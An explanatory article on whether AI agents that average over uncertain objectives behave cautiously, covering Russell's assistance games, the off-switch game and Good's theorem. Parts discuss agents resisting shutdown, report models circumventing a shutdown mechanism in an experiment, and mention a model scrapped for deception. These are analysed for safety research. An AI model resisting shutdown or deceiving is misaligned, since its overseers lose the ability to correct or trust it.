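# Why expected-value maximization under value uncertainty need not produce cautious behavior

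## What does it mean for an AI to be uncertain about what to value?

An AI has value uncertainty when it is uncertain which goal it ought to serve. An ordinary AI agent (a program or robot that perceives and acts) gets one goal from its designers, as a score to maximize or a penalty to minimize. An agent with value uncertainty has several possible goals, a probability for each, and a rule for revising those probabilities when it observes what people do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of building machines this way. He expects them to defer to people, disturb the world as little as they can, and let people switch them off.

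### Utility, averages and beliefs

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected value of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. An expected-value maximizer picks the option with the highest expected value. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces this rule to Antoine Arnauld in 1662 and utility to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money as the measure of value with something internal to the person. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the axioms in 1944.

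Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses an example from Russell in which Alice's AI assistant must decide whether to book her an expensive hotel. The assistant doesn't know what the booking would be worth to her, and considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely. Not booking is worth 0. For simplicity, we can consider only the two ends of that range. Either Alice cares most about comfort and the booking is worth 60 to her, or she cares most about saving money and it is worth −40. With even odds, the expected value of booking is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−40) = 10, the same as for the full range. Since 10 is greater than 0, the assistant books the hotel.

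"Serve Alice's comfort" and "save Alice's money" are candidate objectives, meaning goals that could be the right one given what the assistant knows. The assistant's value uncertainty is its probability distribution over these objectives. The expected value of an action a is the sum of P(θ) × U(a; θ) over every candidate objective θ, where P(θ) is the probability that θ is the right objective and U(a; θ) is the value of a under θ.

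The even odds are the assistant's prior, its distribution before it sees new evidence. Suppose it now learns that Alice took the bus to the airport. It estimates that a thrifty Alice would do this eight times in ten and a comfort-loving Alice four times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Alice is thrifty is now (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or two thirds. This revised distribution is the posterior. The expected value of booking is now 60/3 − 80/3, or about −6.7, so the assistant does not book the hotel.

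Value uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts, which AI systems have handled for decades. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe a worker at an online shop who must decide on a refund without knowing whether the product is faulty or the customer honest. In the statistician Leonard Savage's classical account, the worker's beliefs about the state of the world and "taste" for the possible outcomes determine the choice. Factual uncertainty is part of the beliefs, while value uncertainty is about the taste. A machine helping the worker could be sure that the customer is lying and still not know whether the shop would rather give up twenty euros or lose the customer.

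The definition assumes that the person has a utility function for the machine to be uncertain about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes doubt about which utility function someone has from doubt about whether she has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true function to find. Benavoli and colleagues describe a practical consequence. A person forced to choose between two things she cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will interpret this as irrationality. Most hopeful arguments about value uncertainty rely on this assumption, and they have problems even if it is true.

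### Why designers do not simply write the goal down

One reason to leave an AI uncertain about its objective is that its designers would probably specify the wrong one. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with this warning and adds two cases. King Midas got exactly what he wished for when everything he touched turned to gold. A vacuum robot rewarded each time it cleans up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

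People rarely have this trouble with one another because they don't treat a request as everything somebody wants. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell used the example of sending someone for coffee. The request means that, on the whole, the speaker would rather have coffee than not. It doesn't permit killing anyone or emptying the speaker's bank account to get it. A self-driving car with the fixed goal of reaching the airport lacks this understanding of what else its passenger wants, so its goal would stay the same even if the hospital called to say that the passenger's child was in the emergency room.

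Russell uses social media as his example from deployed systems. He argues that recommendation algorithms that maximize clicks learn to suit users' tastes and also to make users click more predictably. He says only that this may contribute to polarization, and the general point does not depend on whether it does.

A wrong objective would matter less if people could always correct it afterwards, but certainty about its objective can lead an agent to resist correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that an agent needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, only a goal that it cannot achieve while off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that is certain of its objective learns nothing about that objective from a human's attempt to switch it off, so unless the human never makes mistakes, the attempt is only an obstacle.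 The agent would also never ask permission, because it assumes it already knows everything about what people prefer.

Language models have behaved in ways that look like this. Benavoli and colleagues recount an experiment by Schlatter and others, who gave models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to their shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown mechanism and carried on. This behavior fits the argument but is weak evidence that the argument explains it. As Neth notes, nothing in the transformer architecture behind these models obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility, so the models may have carried on for a quite different reason.

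### The proposal

Russell dates his change of mind to about 2013. According to the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* one evening when it struck him that the purpose of AI was, in some sense, the quality of human experience as a whole. Nobody can write that down as a formula, so a machine serving it would have to keep learning what people want and must therefore be uncertain about it.

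The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning formalized this idea. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a person's goal from her behavior by assuming that she pursues it efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using it directly. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her goal will end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to show the robot where the spare beans are.

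Their replacement, which researchers now call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ determines what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it, which both players know. Each player sees the other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the true θ. Unlike an employee, the robot therefore has no interests of its own, and its only disadvantage is that it doesn't know θ.

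In the paper's example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with every value of θ equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is higher. If the robot sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, and its best action is the same as if it knew that θ was the mean, 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected worth of 75, while fifty of each are worth only 50, so the robot makes ninety staples.

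The human also has a reason to teach. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth exactly 1, so on her own she would make the staples. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make ninety more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make fifty of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the same framework, with the two players taking turns in the same way, and stresses that what an action reveals to the robot depends on the human's whole strategy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else.

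Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the proposal to a general audience as three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behavior, which for Russell includes everything people have ever written or filmed.

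Proponents of value uncertainty hope that good conduct will follow from the problem the machine is solving, without a separate rule to impose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would put no specific purpose into the machine, and would instead design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell imagined a machine reasoning that a plan looks fine given what it knows, but "I want to check with the boss before going ahead". Such a machine would also accept being switched off, because people would switch it off only to prevent something they did not want. Russell (2024) still made this case in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, and added that such machines would change only the parts of the world they are sure people want changed. The programme note for his lecture *AI: A Future for Humans* calls them "cautious and minimally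 invasive".

His formal claims are more careful than the slogans. He says that "under certain assumptions" one can prove people will be happy with the result. According to the essay, an uncertain robot has a "non-negative" incentive to let people switch it off, which means the incentive could be zero.

Russell also does not promise perfect agreement between machines and people. In October 2026, OpenAI had just scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information, in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" because it suggests a machine that knows exactly what people want, a goal he thinks is unattainable. This is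 consistent with the older proposal, because if nobody can give a machine the right objective, the machine should not act as though it has one.

### Three kinds of caution

"Cautious" in descriptions like these covers at least three behaviors: avoiding actions that could turn out very badly, keeping options open, and consulting people. A machine can do any one of these without the others. Careful people often do all three, which makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

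In the example of Alice's trip, suppose that some of the hotels in town are firetraps. One assistant might rule out every hotel with a bad fire record, then book a non-refundable room at one of the others without asking her. It avoids the disaster but is not careful in any other way. A second assistant always books at a refundable rate, so that Alice can cancel up to the last evening, but it ignores the fire records and never asks her anything. A third might ask Alice before every booking and abide by her answer, but propose only non-refundable rooms, half of them in firetraps, which she could approve if she has not read the fire records.

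The behaviors can also conflict. While the assistant waits for Alice to reply, someone else may book the last refundable room. If a storm is coming and the only safe room left is non-refundable, the assistant has to book it at once to avoid the worst outcome.

Russell's list of expected behaviors only partly matches these three. Deferring to human control is consultation. "Empowering" actions, which expand what a person can do next, keep options open. His minimally invasive machine, which leaves alone whatever it cannot put a value on, will usually do little harm and close off few options, but leaving things alone will not prevent a disaster that is already on its way.

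Averaging over candidate objectives by itself produces none of the three cautious behaviors. The assistant with even odds on comfort and thrift books the expensive room, despite the even chance that this leaves Alice 40 worse off. If its only choices are to book or not, it will accept a non-refundable rate and won't ask her first. An assistant certain that the booking was worth exactly 10 would do the same. In his essay, Russell concedes that when nothing can resolve the uncertainty, one can average it out and be left with an ordinary problem that has a single definite objective. He argues that this step is invalid when further evidence about the true objective might arrive.

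An expected-value maximizer has reason to be cautious when it can learn more about what to value, not merely because it is uncertain. In the off-switch game, the simplest model of a robot that consults a human, the robot defers because it can learn from the human's decision. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of delaying an irreversible act while information comes in. Neither the game nor quasi-option value gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. Giving them more weight requires risk aversion, which is a different decision rule.

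The hotel case shows the effect of learning. Suppose the assistant can wait to see how Alice gets to the airport without losing any value by waiting. There is a 40% chance that she skips the bus, in which case booking is worth 35 on average. If she takes the bus, the assistant will not book and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 14, compared with 10 for booking now, so the assistant waits. If waiting would reduce that value by more than 4, or if the assistant would find out how she travels only after paying for the room, it books immediately, even though it is just as uncertain about Alice.

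## Does averaging over candidate objectives make an agent cautious?

Russell concedes that an agent that can learn nothing more about its objective may as well act on the average of the candidate objectives. Maximizing expected value over a hundred candidates then leads to the same behavior, cautious or not, as maximizing their mean.

### The mean-reward lemma

Researchers usually state this result for a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time. In each state, the agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and its value is the average total reward the agent collects by following it, with later rewards counting for less.

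Take any fixed policy π. How often the agent passes through a state s depends on π and on how the world works, but not on R. Let w(s) be the expected number of visits to s, again with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is then

V(π; R) = Σ w(s) × R(s), summed over all states s.

Now suppose that R is uncertain. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the weights w(s) are constants, so

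E[V(π; R)] = Σ w(s) × E[R(s)] = V(π; R̄).

Here R̄ is the mean reward function, which gives each state its average reward across the candidates. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a version of inverse reinforcement learning that produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function. Searching directly for a policy that does well across the distribution is difficult, but they showed that the best policy for the mean reward function "gives the same answer". They state the theorem for a family of ways to combine a policy's losses from different starting states, but their proof covers only the plain sum. If the combined loss is the square root of the summed squares, for example, it also matters whether losses at different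 states occur together, and the mean reward function can give the wrong policy. Expected-value maximization needs only the plain sum. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the result to any probability distribution over reward functions.

The idea is older than the 2007 proof. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) designed a program to advise pregnant women on tests that can detect Down's syndrome but can also cause a miscarriage. A new patient's feelings about these outcomes are unknown, so the program starts from a distribution of utilities, which could come from similar patients. To find the best strategy, it replaces the uncertain utility of each outcome with its mean, a step that Chajewska and colleagues call "easy (and well-known)". If the program asked no questions, it would give the same advice to every woman with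 the same medical risks, whatever her preferences. Doctors were already doing something similar, often using one "universal" utility function that led them to recommend testing to all women above 35.

In their paper on the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also call the lemma well known, and they state its assumption that the agent cannot learn more about its reward function. In the proof, this assumption keeps w(s) the same whichever R is true. An agent that could find out which candidate was right would visit different states depending on what it found. Its visits would then be correlated with the rewards, and it could do better than the best policy for R̄. The agent must not even see the rewards it collects if these would reveal R.

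For an agent that does learn, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) averages the reward functions using probabilities that depend on the agent's whole history. This still gives a single function, but it scores entire histories, so what the agent learns along the way affects its score. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) connects the cases with and without learning. Its agent acts under uncertainty until a correction reveals the true reward function at a random time. As the expected wait for this correction goes to infinity, maximizing the mean reward becomes optimal.

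Ramachandran and Amir suggest that, without other information, a program can treat the rewards of all states as independent draws from one distribution. The mean reward is then the same in every state, so by the lemma, every policy has the same expected value for an agent that has this prior and no chance to learn. Such an agent has no reason to prefer leaving the world alone to wrecking it.

### A bold act and a mild act

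Suppose a machine looks after a lake for a town. It can dredge the whole lake, which is the bold option, or clear some weeds by hand, which is the mild one. It has three candidate objectives: improving the swimming, improving the boating, and protecting the wildlife. The machine will learn nothing more about which one the town cares about.

| | Swimming (probability 0.5) | Boating (0.3) | Wildlife (0.2) | Mean |
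|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dredge the lake | +10 | +10 | −15 | 5 |
| Clear weeds by hand | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2 |

The expected value of dredging is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so the machine dredges. It accepts a 20% chance of serious harm, although clearing by hand would do some good whichever objective was right.

A much wider range of outcomes would not change the decision. Suppose that dredging scored +30 for swimming, 0 for boating and −50 for wildlife. Dredging would then have an even chance of doing no good and a one-in-five chance of a far worse disaster. The mean would still be 5, so the machine would still dredge. A worst-case or risk-averse rule could favor leaving the weeds.

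### Comparing units across objectives

The table assumes that one point for wildlife is worth as much as one point for swimming. If someone measures wildlife in units a third of the size, its scores triple, to −45 for dredging and +6 for clearing by hand. The mean for dredging falls to 5 + 3 − 9 = −1, and the mean for clearing by hand rises to 1 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.8, so the machine no longer dredges. Its choice changes once the wildlife scores are multiplied by more than about 1.9.

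Tripling every wildlife score leaves the wildlife objective itself unchanged, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms determine a utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The ranking of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, stays the same. But when the machine averages across objectives, tripling the wildlife scores has the same effect on its choices as raising the probability of the wildlife objective from 20% to about 43%. A machine might therefore look cautious only because its designer happened to choose small units, and therefore large scores, for the objective that the bold act would harm.

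Boutilier (2003) calls this average of averages "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions made with it are sensitive to how one represents each utility function. The difficulty is worse when the candidates are moral theories. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, dividing each agent's credence (its degree of belief) among theories. One theory might be utilitarian and count only total well-being, while another judges actions by whether they follow rules. If a programmer measures the first theory in "utils" and the second in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that such different theories have a common scale.

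Some proposals supply a common scale. Chajewska and colleagues give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1 for every patient. This is convenient when everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst, but it assumes that the gap between them matters equally to everyone. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hold that many moral theories share a scale that does not depend on any one of them. That would make comparisons between theories meaningful, but a programmer would still have to find out where each theory's scores fall on the scale.

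Another method, variance normalization, gives each objective's scores the same spread by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For the lake, the swimming scores of 10 and 2 become +1 and −1, and so do the boating scores. The wildlife scores of −15 and 2 become −1 and +1. Dredging now averages 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6 and clearing by hand averages −0.6, whatever the original units. But dredging would win by the same margin if its wildlife score were −15 million. With only two options, this normalization turns the average into a vote weighted by each objective's probability, and the size of the harm has no effect.

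Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, rejects statistical normalization because it makes the decision rule insensitive to stakes. Ecoffet and Lehman's version has less of this problem because it divides by the typical spread over all the situations the agent meets. A theory that assigns unusually high stakes to one decision therefore has more influence on that decision and less on others.

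Nash voting needs no common scale across theories. Each theory has its own trained subagent, and every subagent has the same budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the largest total. A subagent that only slightly prefers one action can still spend its entire budget on it. An option that is no theory's favorite therefore cannot win, even if it seems to be the best compromise, which makes Nash voting a poor way to get moderate behavior.

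The lemma also applies after normalization. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that, with the normalizing factors held fixed, their variance method is equivalent to training on one reward function in which each theory has a fixed weight. The agent again behaves as if it were certain of a single objective, which depends partly on the choice of normalization.

### Improbable objectives with very high stakes

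When stakes do count across objectives, an objective that is almost certainly wrong can determine the decision. Baker describes someone who could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. The person gives one third of her credence to Kantian ethics, which scores telling the truth at 10 and lying at −100, and two thirds to classical utilitarianism, which scores telling the truth at 1 and lying at 2. Telling the truth has an expected value of 4 and lying −32, so she tells the truth, although she thinks it twice as likely that she ought to lie.

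Baker's example looks like caution, and an unlikely objective can have the same effect. Suppose the lake machine gives a probability of one in a thousand to a fourth objective, under which the lake is sacred and dredging scores −10,000. The expected value of dredging then falls by 10 points to about −5, so the machine clears the weeds by hand.

The effect is just as strong in the other direction. If dredging scored +10,000 on the unlikely objective, the machine would dredge even if dredging scored −5 on swimming, boating and wildlife. The expected value of dredging would be about 5, compared with 2 for clearing by hand. Philosophers call this kind of domination fanaticism. Their standard case is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises to produce an astronomical amount of good in exchange for someone's wallet. An expected-value maximizer that gives the promise any nonzero probability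 seems to have to hand over the wallet if the promised good is large enough.

If an agent gives some probability to a theory on which an act is infinitely good and some to a theory on which it is infinitely bad, the act has no defined expected value. Baker quotes MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's admission that this problem, left unaddressed, "simply breaks" expected-value maximization. The agent might then do nothing, but it might equally do anything else, because the rule no longer ranks its options.

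One remedy is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. Baker replies that this fails if even one candidate has no limit, and that a person who is really uncertain about morality cannot rule out every such candidate. One such candidate is the view that each additional happy life adds as much value as the last.

Unlike Baker's moral agent, the designer of a machine writes the list of candidate objectives and can bound them all. But if what people value has no bound, the true objective will then be missing from the list. A bound also weakens the penalties that were restraining the agent. If all scores are limited to between −100 and 100, the machine dredges, because the sacred-lake objective lowers the expected value of dredging by only a tenth of a point.

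### All-or-nothing allocation

An agent that divides a resource among objectives might seem likely to hedge. Suppose that the town gives its machine a budget to split between a beach and a nature reserve. The probability that swimming is the right objective is 0.55, and the probability that wildlife is right is 0.45. Every euro spent on the beach adds equally to the swimming score, and every euro spent on the reserve adds the same amount to the wildlife score. If a share x goes to the beach, the expected value is

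0.55x + 0.45(1 − x) = 0.45 + 0.10x.

The expected value is highest when x is 1, so the whole budget goes to the beach. If the probability of swimming later fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the whole budget would move to the reserve.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that is rewarded for standing on either the square to its left or the square to its right, but is unsure which. It gives "left" a probability of 50.1%, so it goes left and stays there forever. Armstrong argues that this is more sensible than it looks. A robot that walked back and forth would waste turns in between, so before anyone knows which reward function will turn out more probable, both would score better on average if the robot committed to one side. Armstrong thinks the behavior seems wrong to people largely because their own values have diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much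 friendship and no fun is worse than one with a normal amount of each.

Diminishing returns change the allocation. If the value of each project grows with the logarithm of its share, the machine maximizes 0.55 ln x + 0.45 ln(1 − x), where x is the beach's share of the budget. At the best split, moving a little money either way makes no difference, so 0.55/x = 0.45/(1 − x), which gives 55% to the beach and 45% to the reserve. With logarithmic value, each candidate gets a share equal to its probability, so small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the split.

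Whether averaging makes an agent cautious depends on the available options as well as the shape of the returns. Armstrong adds a compromise square to the robot's world, worth 0.7 under the "left" reward function and 0.5 under "right". Its average is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left square, so the robot takes the compromise. In another version, one square is worth 1.5 under "left" and −0.1 under "right". Its average is 0.70, so the robot goes there, even though the square has negative value if "right" is correct.

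### Where the restraint comes from

Defenders of value uncertainty can reply that human values are more like the logarithmic case than the linear one, since people want some of many different things and regard certain outcomes as terrible. A sensible list of candidates would include such objectives, so an agent that averaged over them would act cautiously. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude from their experiments that moral uncertainty can help curb the extreme behavior that comes from committing to a single theory.

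The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a way to penalize killing severely and still leave an agent able to act. The total value of saving lives levels off at 100, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a killing, but a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone lowers expected value by only a thousandth of a point, so the agent may still drive a friend to the airport. The encyclopedia calls the alternative, ranking the ban on killing above every other consideration, implausibly fanatical, because the agent would have to minimize the chance of killing someone no matter what else it had to give up.

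Such penalties and diminishing returns restrain an expected-value maximizer whether or not it is uncertain about its objective. Suppose a machine is certain that the town wants both a beach and a reserve, and that their combined value is 0.55 ln x + 0.45 ln(1 − x). It splits the budget 55 to 45, exactly as the uncertain machine did. If the uncertainty stays but the returns become linear, the restraint disappears. Similarly, a machine that is certain dredging is worth −1 and clearing by hand is worth 2.8 will leave the lake undredged.

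Uncertainty does help when it adds an objective that the designer would otherwise leave out. A designer who thinks swimming is probably what matters can still include wildlife as an objective with a probability of 20%. If the penalty for harming wildlife is large enough, the machine will not dredge, whereas a machine built only to improve the swimming would. This is probably the best reading of Ecoffet and Lehman's conclusion, since they compare an uncertain agent with agents committed to one theory.

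But uncertainty about the objective can also make a machine less cautious. With the scores in the original table, a machine that was certain wildlife was the right objective would clear weeds by hand. If it instead assigned an 80% chance to the right objective being swimming or boating, it would dredge.

Whether uncertainty restrains an agent therefore depends on which objectives are on the list and how much weight each one has. Armstrong sees two reasons to expect trouble. What people really want is complicated, so a learning method that favors simple explanations will give it a low probability. It may also be hard to achieve, and an agent maximizing the average will then put most of its effort into objectives that are easier to satisfy. Designers who rely on uncertainty for restraint must already have the right penalties and diminishing returns on the list, with enough probability to affect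 what the agent does, and value uncertainty was supposed to spare them much of that work.

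## Why would an uncertain agent ask first or let itself be switched off?

The lake machine dredges because it has no way to find out what the town wants. Suppose it can instead propose dredging and wait for the town, which knows the right objective, to say yes or no. The town will agree if it cares about swimming or boating and refuse if it cares about wildlife. A refusal leaves the lake as it was and scores 0, so proposing is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Dredging without asking is worth 5, so the machine asks. It still maximizes a plain average over the same three objectives with the same probabilities.

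Asking first helps an uncertain agent because the answer depends on which objective is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised the off-switch game to show that, for the same reason, a robot can have an incentive to leave its off switch working.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is whatever the human gets:

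| | Human switches the robot off | Human lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount that Nate Soares and others tried in 2015 to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The off-switch game can give the robot a positive incentive to wait because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning controlled the switch instead, the robot would get to go ahead with some fixed probability p, whatever U was. Waiting would then be worth p × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so it could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

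Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot assigns some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0.

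We can prove this by comparing waiting with each alternative. Waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Acting at once gives the same result except when U is negative, so waiting beats acting by the average harm the human prevents, E[max(−U, 0)]. Waiting beats switching off by the average benefit the human lets through, E[max(U, 0)]. Δ is the smaller of these averages. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if U could be either positive or negative.

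This is the strongest argument that uncertainty produces deference. It requires no rule about shutdown and no penalty for resisting. It works even if the robot is 99.9% sure that its action is good, because the remaining 0.1% makes waiting strictly better. The human only has to say whether she wants the action to go ahead, without writing down her values or saying how much she likes the proposal. The argument holds for any probability distribution under which the action might be good and might be bad, whereas the lake machine's choice depended on the exact probability of each objective.

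A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, and it does strictly better by bypassing the human if she might decide wrongly. An uncertain robot can also have reason to bypass a human whose answers are unreliable, but it will tolerate some mistakes.

### Asking Alice about the hotel

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses the hotel example to show what asking adds. With values from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10. If the assistant proposes the hotel first, Alice agrees when the booking has positive value and refuses when it has negative value. She has a 60% chance of agreeing, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance of refusing, with a value of 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

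Asking helps because Alice's answer tells the assistant whether to book, even though it could have made either choice without her. The gain of 8 is the expected harm she prevents, a 40% chance of a bad booking times an average loss of 20.

If the range were −60 to 40, the average would be −10, and an assistant that could not ask would not book. Asking would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so an assistant that could ask would propose the hotel instead of dropping it. Being able to consult Alice can therefore make an assistant bolder as well as more restrained.

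A wider spread of possible values makes asking more useful, and more confidence makes it less useful. In the simplified version of the example, where the booking is worth either 60 or −40 with even odds, the average is still 10 but asking is worth 30. Neth considers an assistant that thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that Alice will want the room. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant still asks, but it gains only half a point.

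### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their argument as "exactly analogous" to an older result, that an expected-value maximizer never expects to do worse by collecting free information before it decides. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence, when one based on less may be equally correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey had also proved a version in an unpublished note, and Savage included one in his 1954 book.

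Suppose an agent must choose one act from a finite set, and can first make an observation with several possible results. Let P(e) be the probability of result e, and let V(a | e) be the expected value of act a once the agent has seen e. The two ways of deciding are worth

choosing now: max over a of Σ P(e) × V(a | e)

observing first: Σ P(e) × max over a of V(a | e).

The sums run over all possible results. Good's theorem is that observing first is worth at least as much as choosing now.

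To prove the theorem, let a* be the best act for an agent that chooses now. Whatever result e the agent sees, a* is still available, so the best act after seeing e is worth at least V(a* | e). Multiplying by P(e) and summing over the results gives the theorem. Observing first is strictly better unless a* remains a best act after every possible result.

This is why seeing how Alice got to the airport was useful. If she took the bus, the assistant's best act changed from booking to not booking.

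In the off-switch game, the observation is the human's yes or no. A rational human says yes exactly when the action is worth doing, so a robot that heard her answer and then chose for itself would do what she had decided. Neth points out that deferring still differs from learning, because a robot that defers gives up the ability to overrule her answer. Deferring and learning lead to the same action when the human is always right, but they can lead to different actions when her answers may mislead.

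Good's theorem relies on several assumptions, some of which Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws out:

- The agent maximizes expected utility and has a precise probability for everything relevant. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer to avoid information.
- The information is free, so that getting it leaves the agent with the same acts and the same utilities. Asking Alice would break this assumption if the question itself changed what she wanted.
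- The observation does not disturb what the agent is observing. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it still works.
- The agent's choice is not evidence about the state of the world. The theorem fails in decision theories that count such evidence when they evaluate an act.
- The possible results are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and the agent learns which one is true.
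- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that makes a proposition more or less probable without settling whether it is true, such as a half-heard reply.

An assistant can use the same calculation to decide which questions to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies it to conversations, modeling them as assistance games in which the agent can ask the user to clarify a request. The user's reward is the value of the resulting state under her true goal, minus penalties for burdens such as the effort of reading questions and writing answers. A question is therefore worth asking only if the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds the penalties it adds.

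### Agents that doubt their own updating

An agent can be good at Bayesian updating and still doubt that it will update correctly next time. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that such an agent may do better on average by refusing free information.

In one of his examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she does not know. A mild bet wins or loses 1, and a reckless bet wins 2 or loses 10. Before the first toss, heads and tails seem equally likely to her, so no bet is better than not betting, which is worth 0. Ann can watch the first toss for free before deciding. Whichever side comes up, she will then think the second toss has a two-thirds chance of landing the same way.

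If Ann watches and updates correctly, she makes the mild bet on that side, which is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But she suspects she might overreact to the first toss and make the reckless bet, which is worth 2 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3 = −2. If the probability of overreacting is ε, watching is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative when ε is greater than 1/7, in which case Ann should look away.

Neth also proves a more general result, assuming that outcomes can have any utility between 0 and 1 and that the agent's updating errors are unrelated to which act is actually best. For any agent with even the slightest doubt about its updating, there is some choice for which it should refuse free information. In his 2025 paper, Neth argues that advanced AI agents would have such doubts. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents can at best approximate it. An agent that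 understands it is a physical system will also know that it can malfunction.

This is a sound objection to the claim that a rational agent always welcomes free information. But the theorem shows only that such choices exist, not that an agent will face them often. If Ann thinks she has a 10% chance of overreacting, watching is still worth 0.1, so she should watch.

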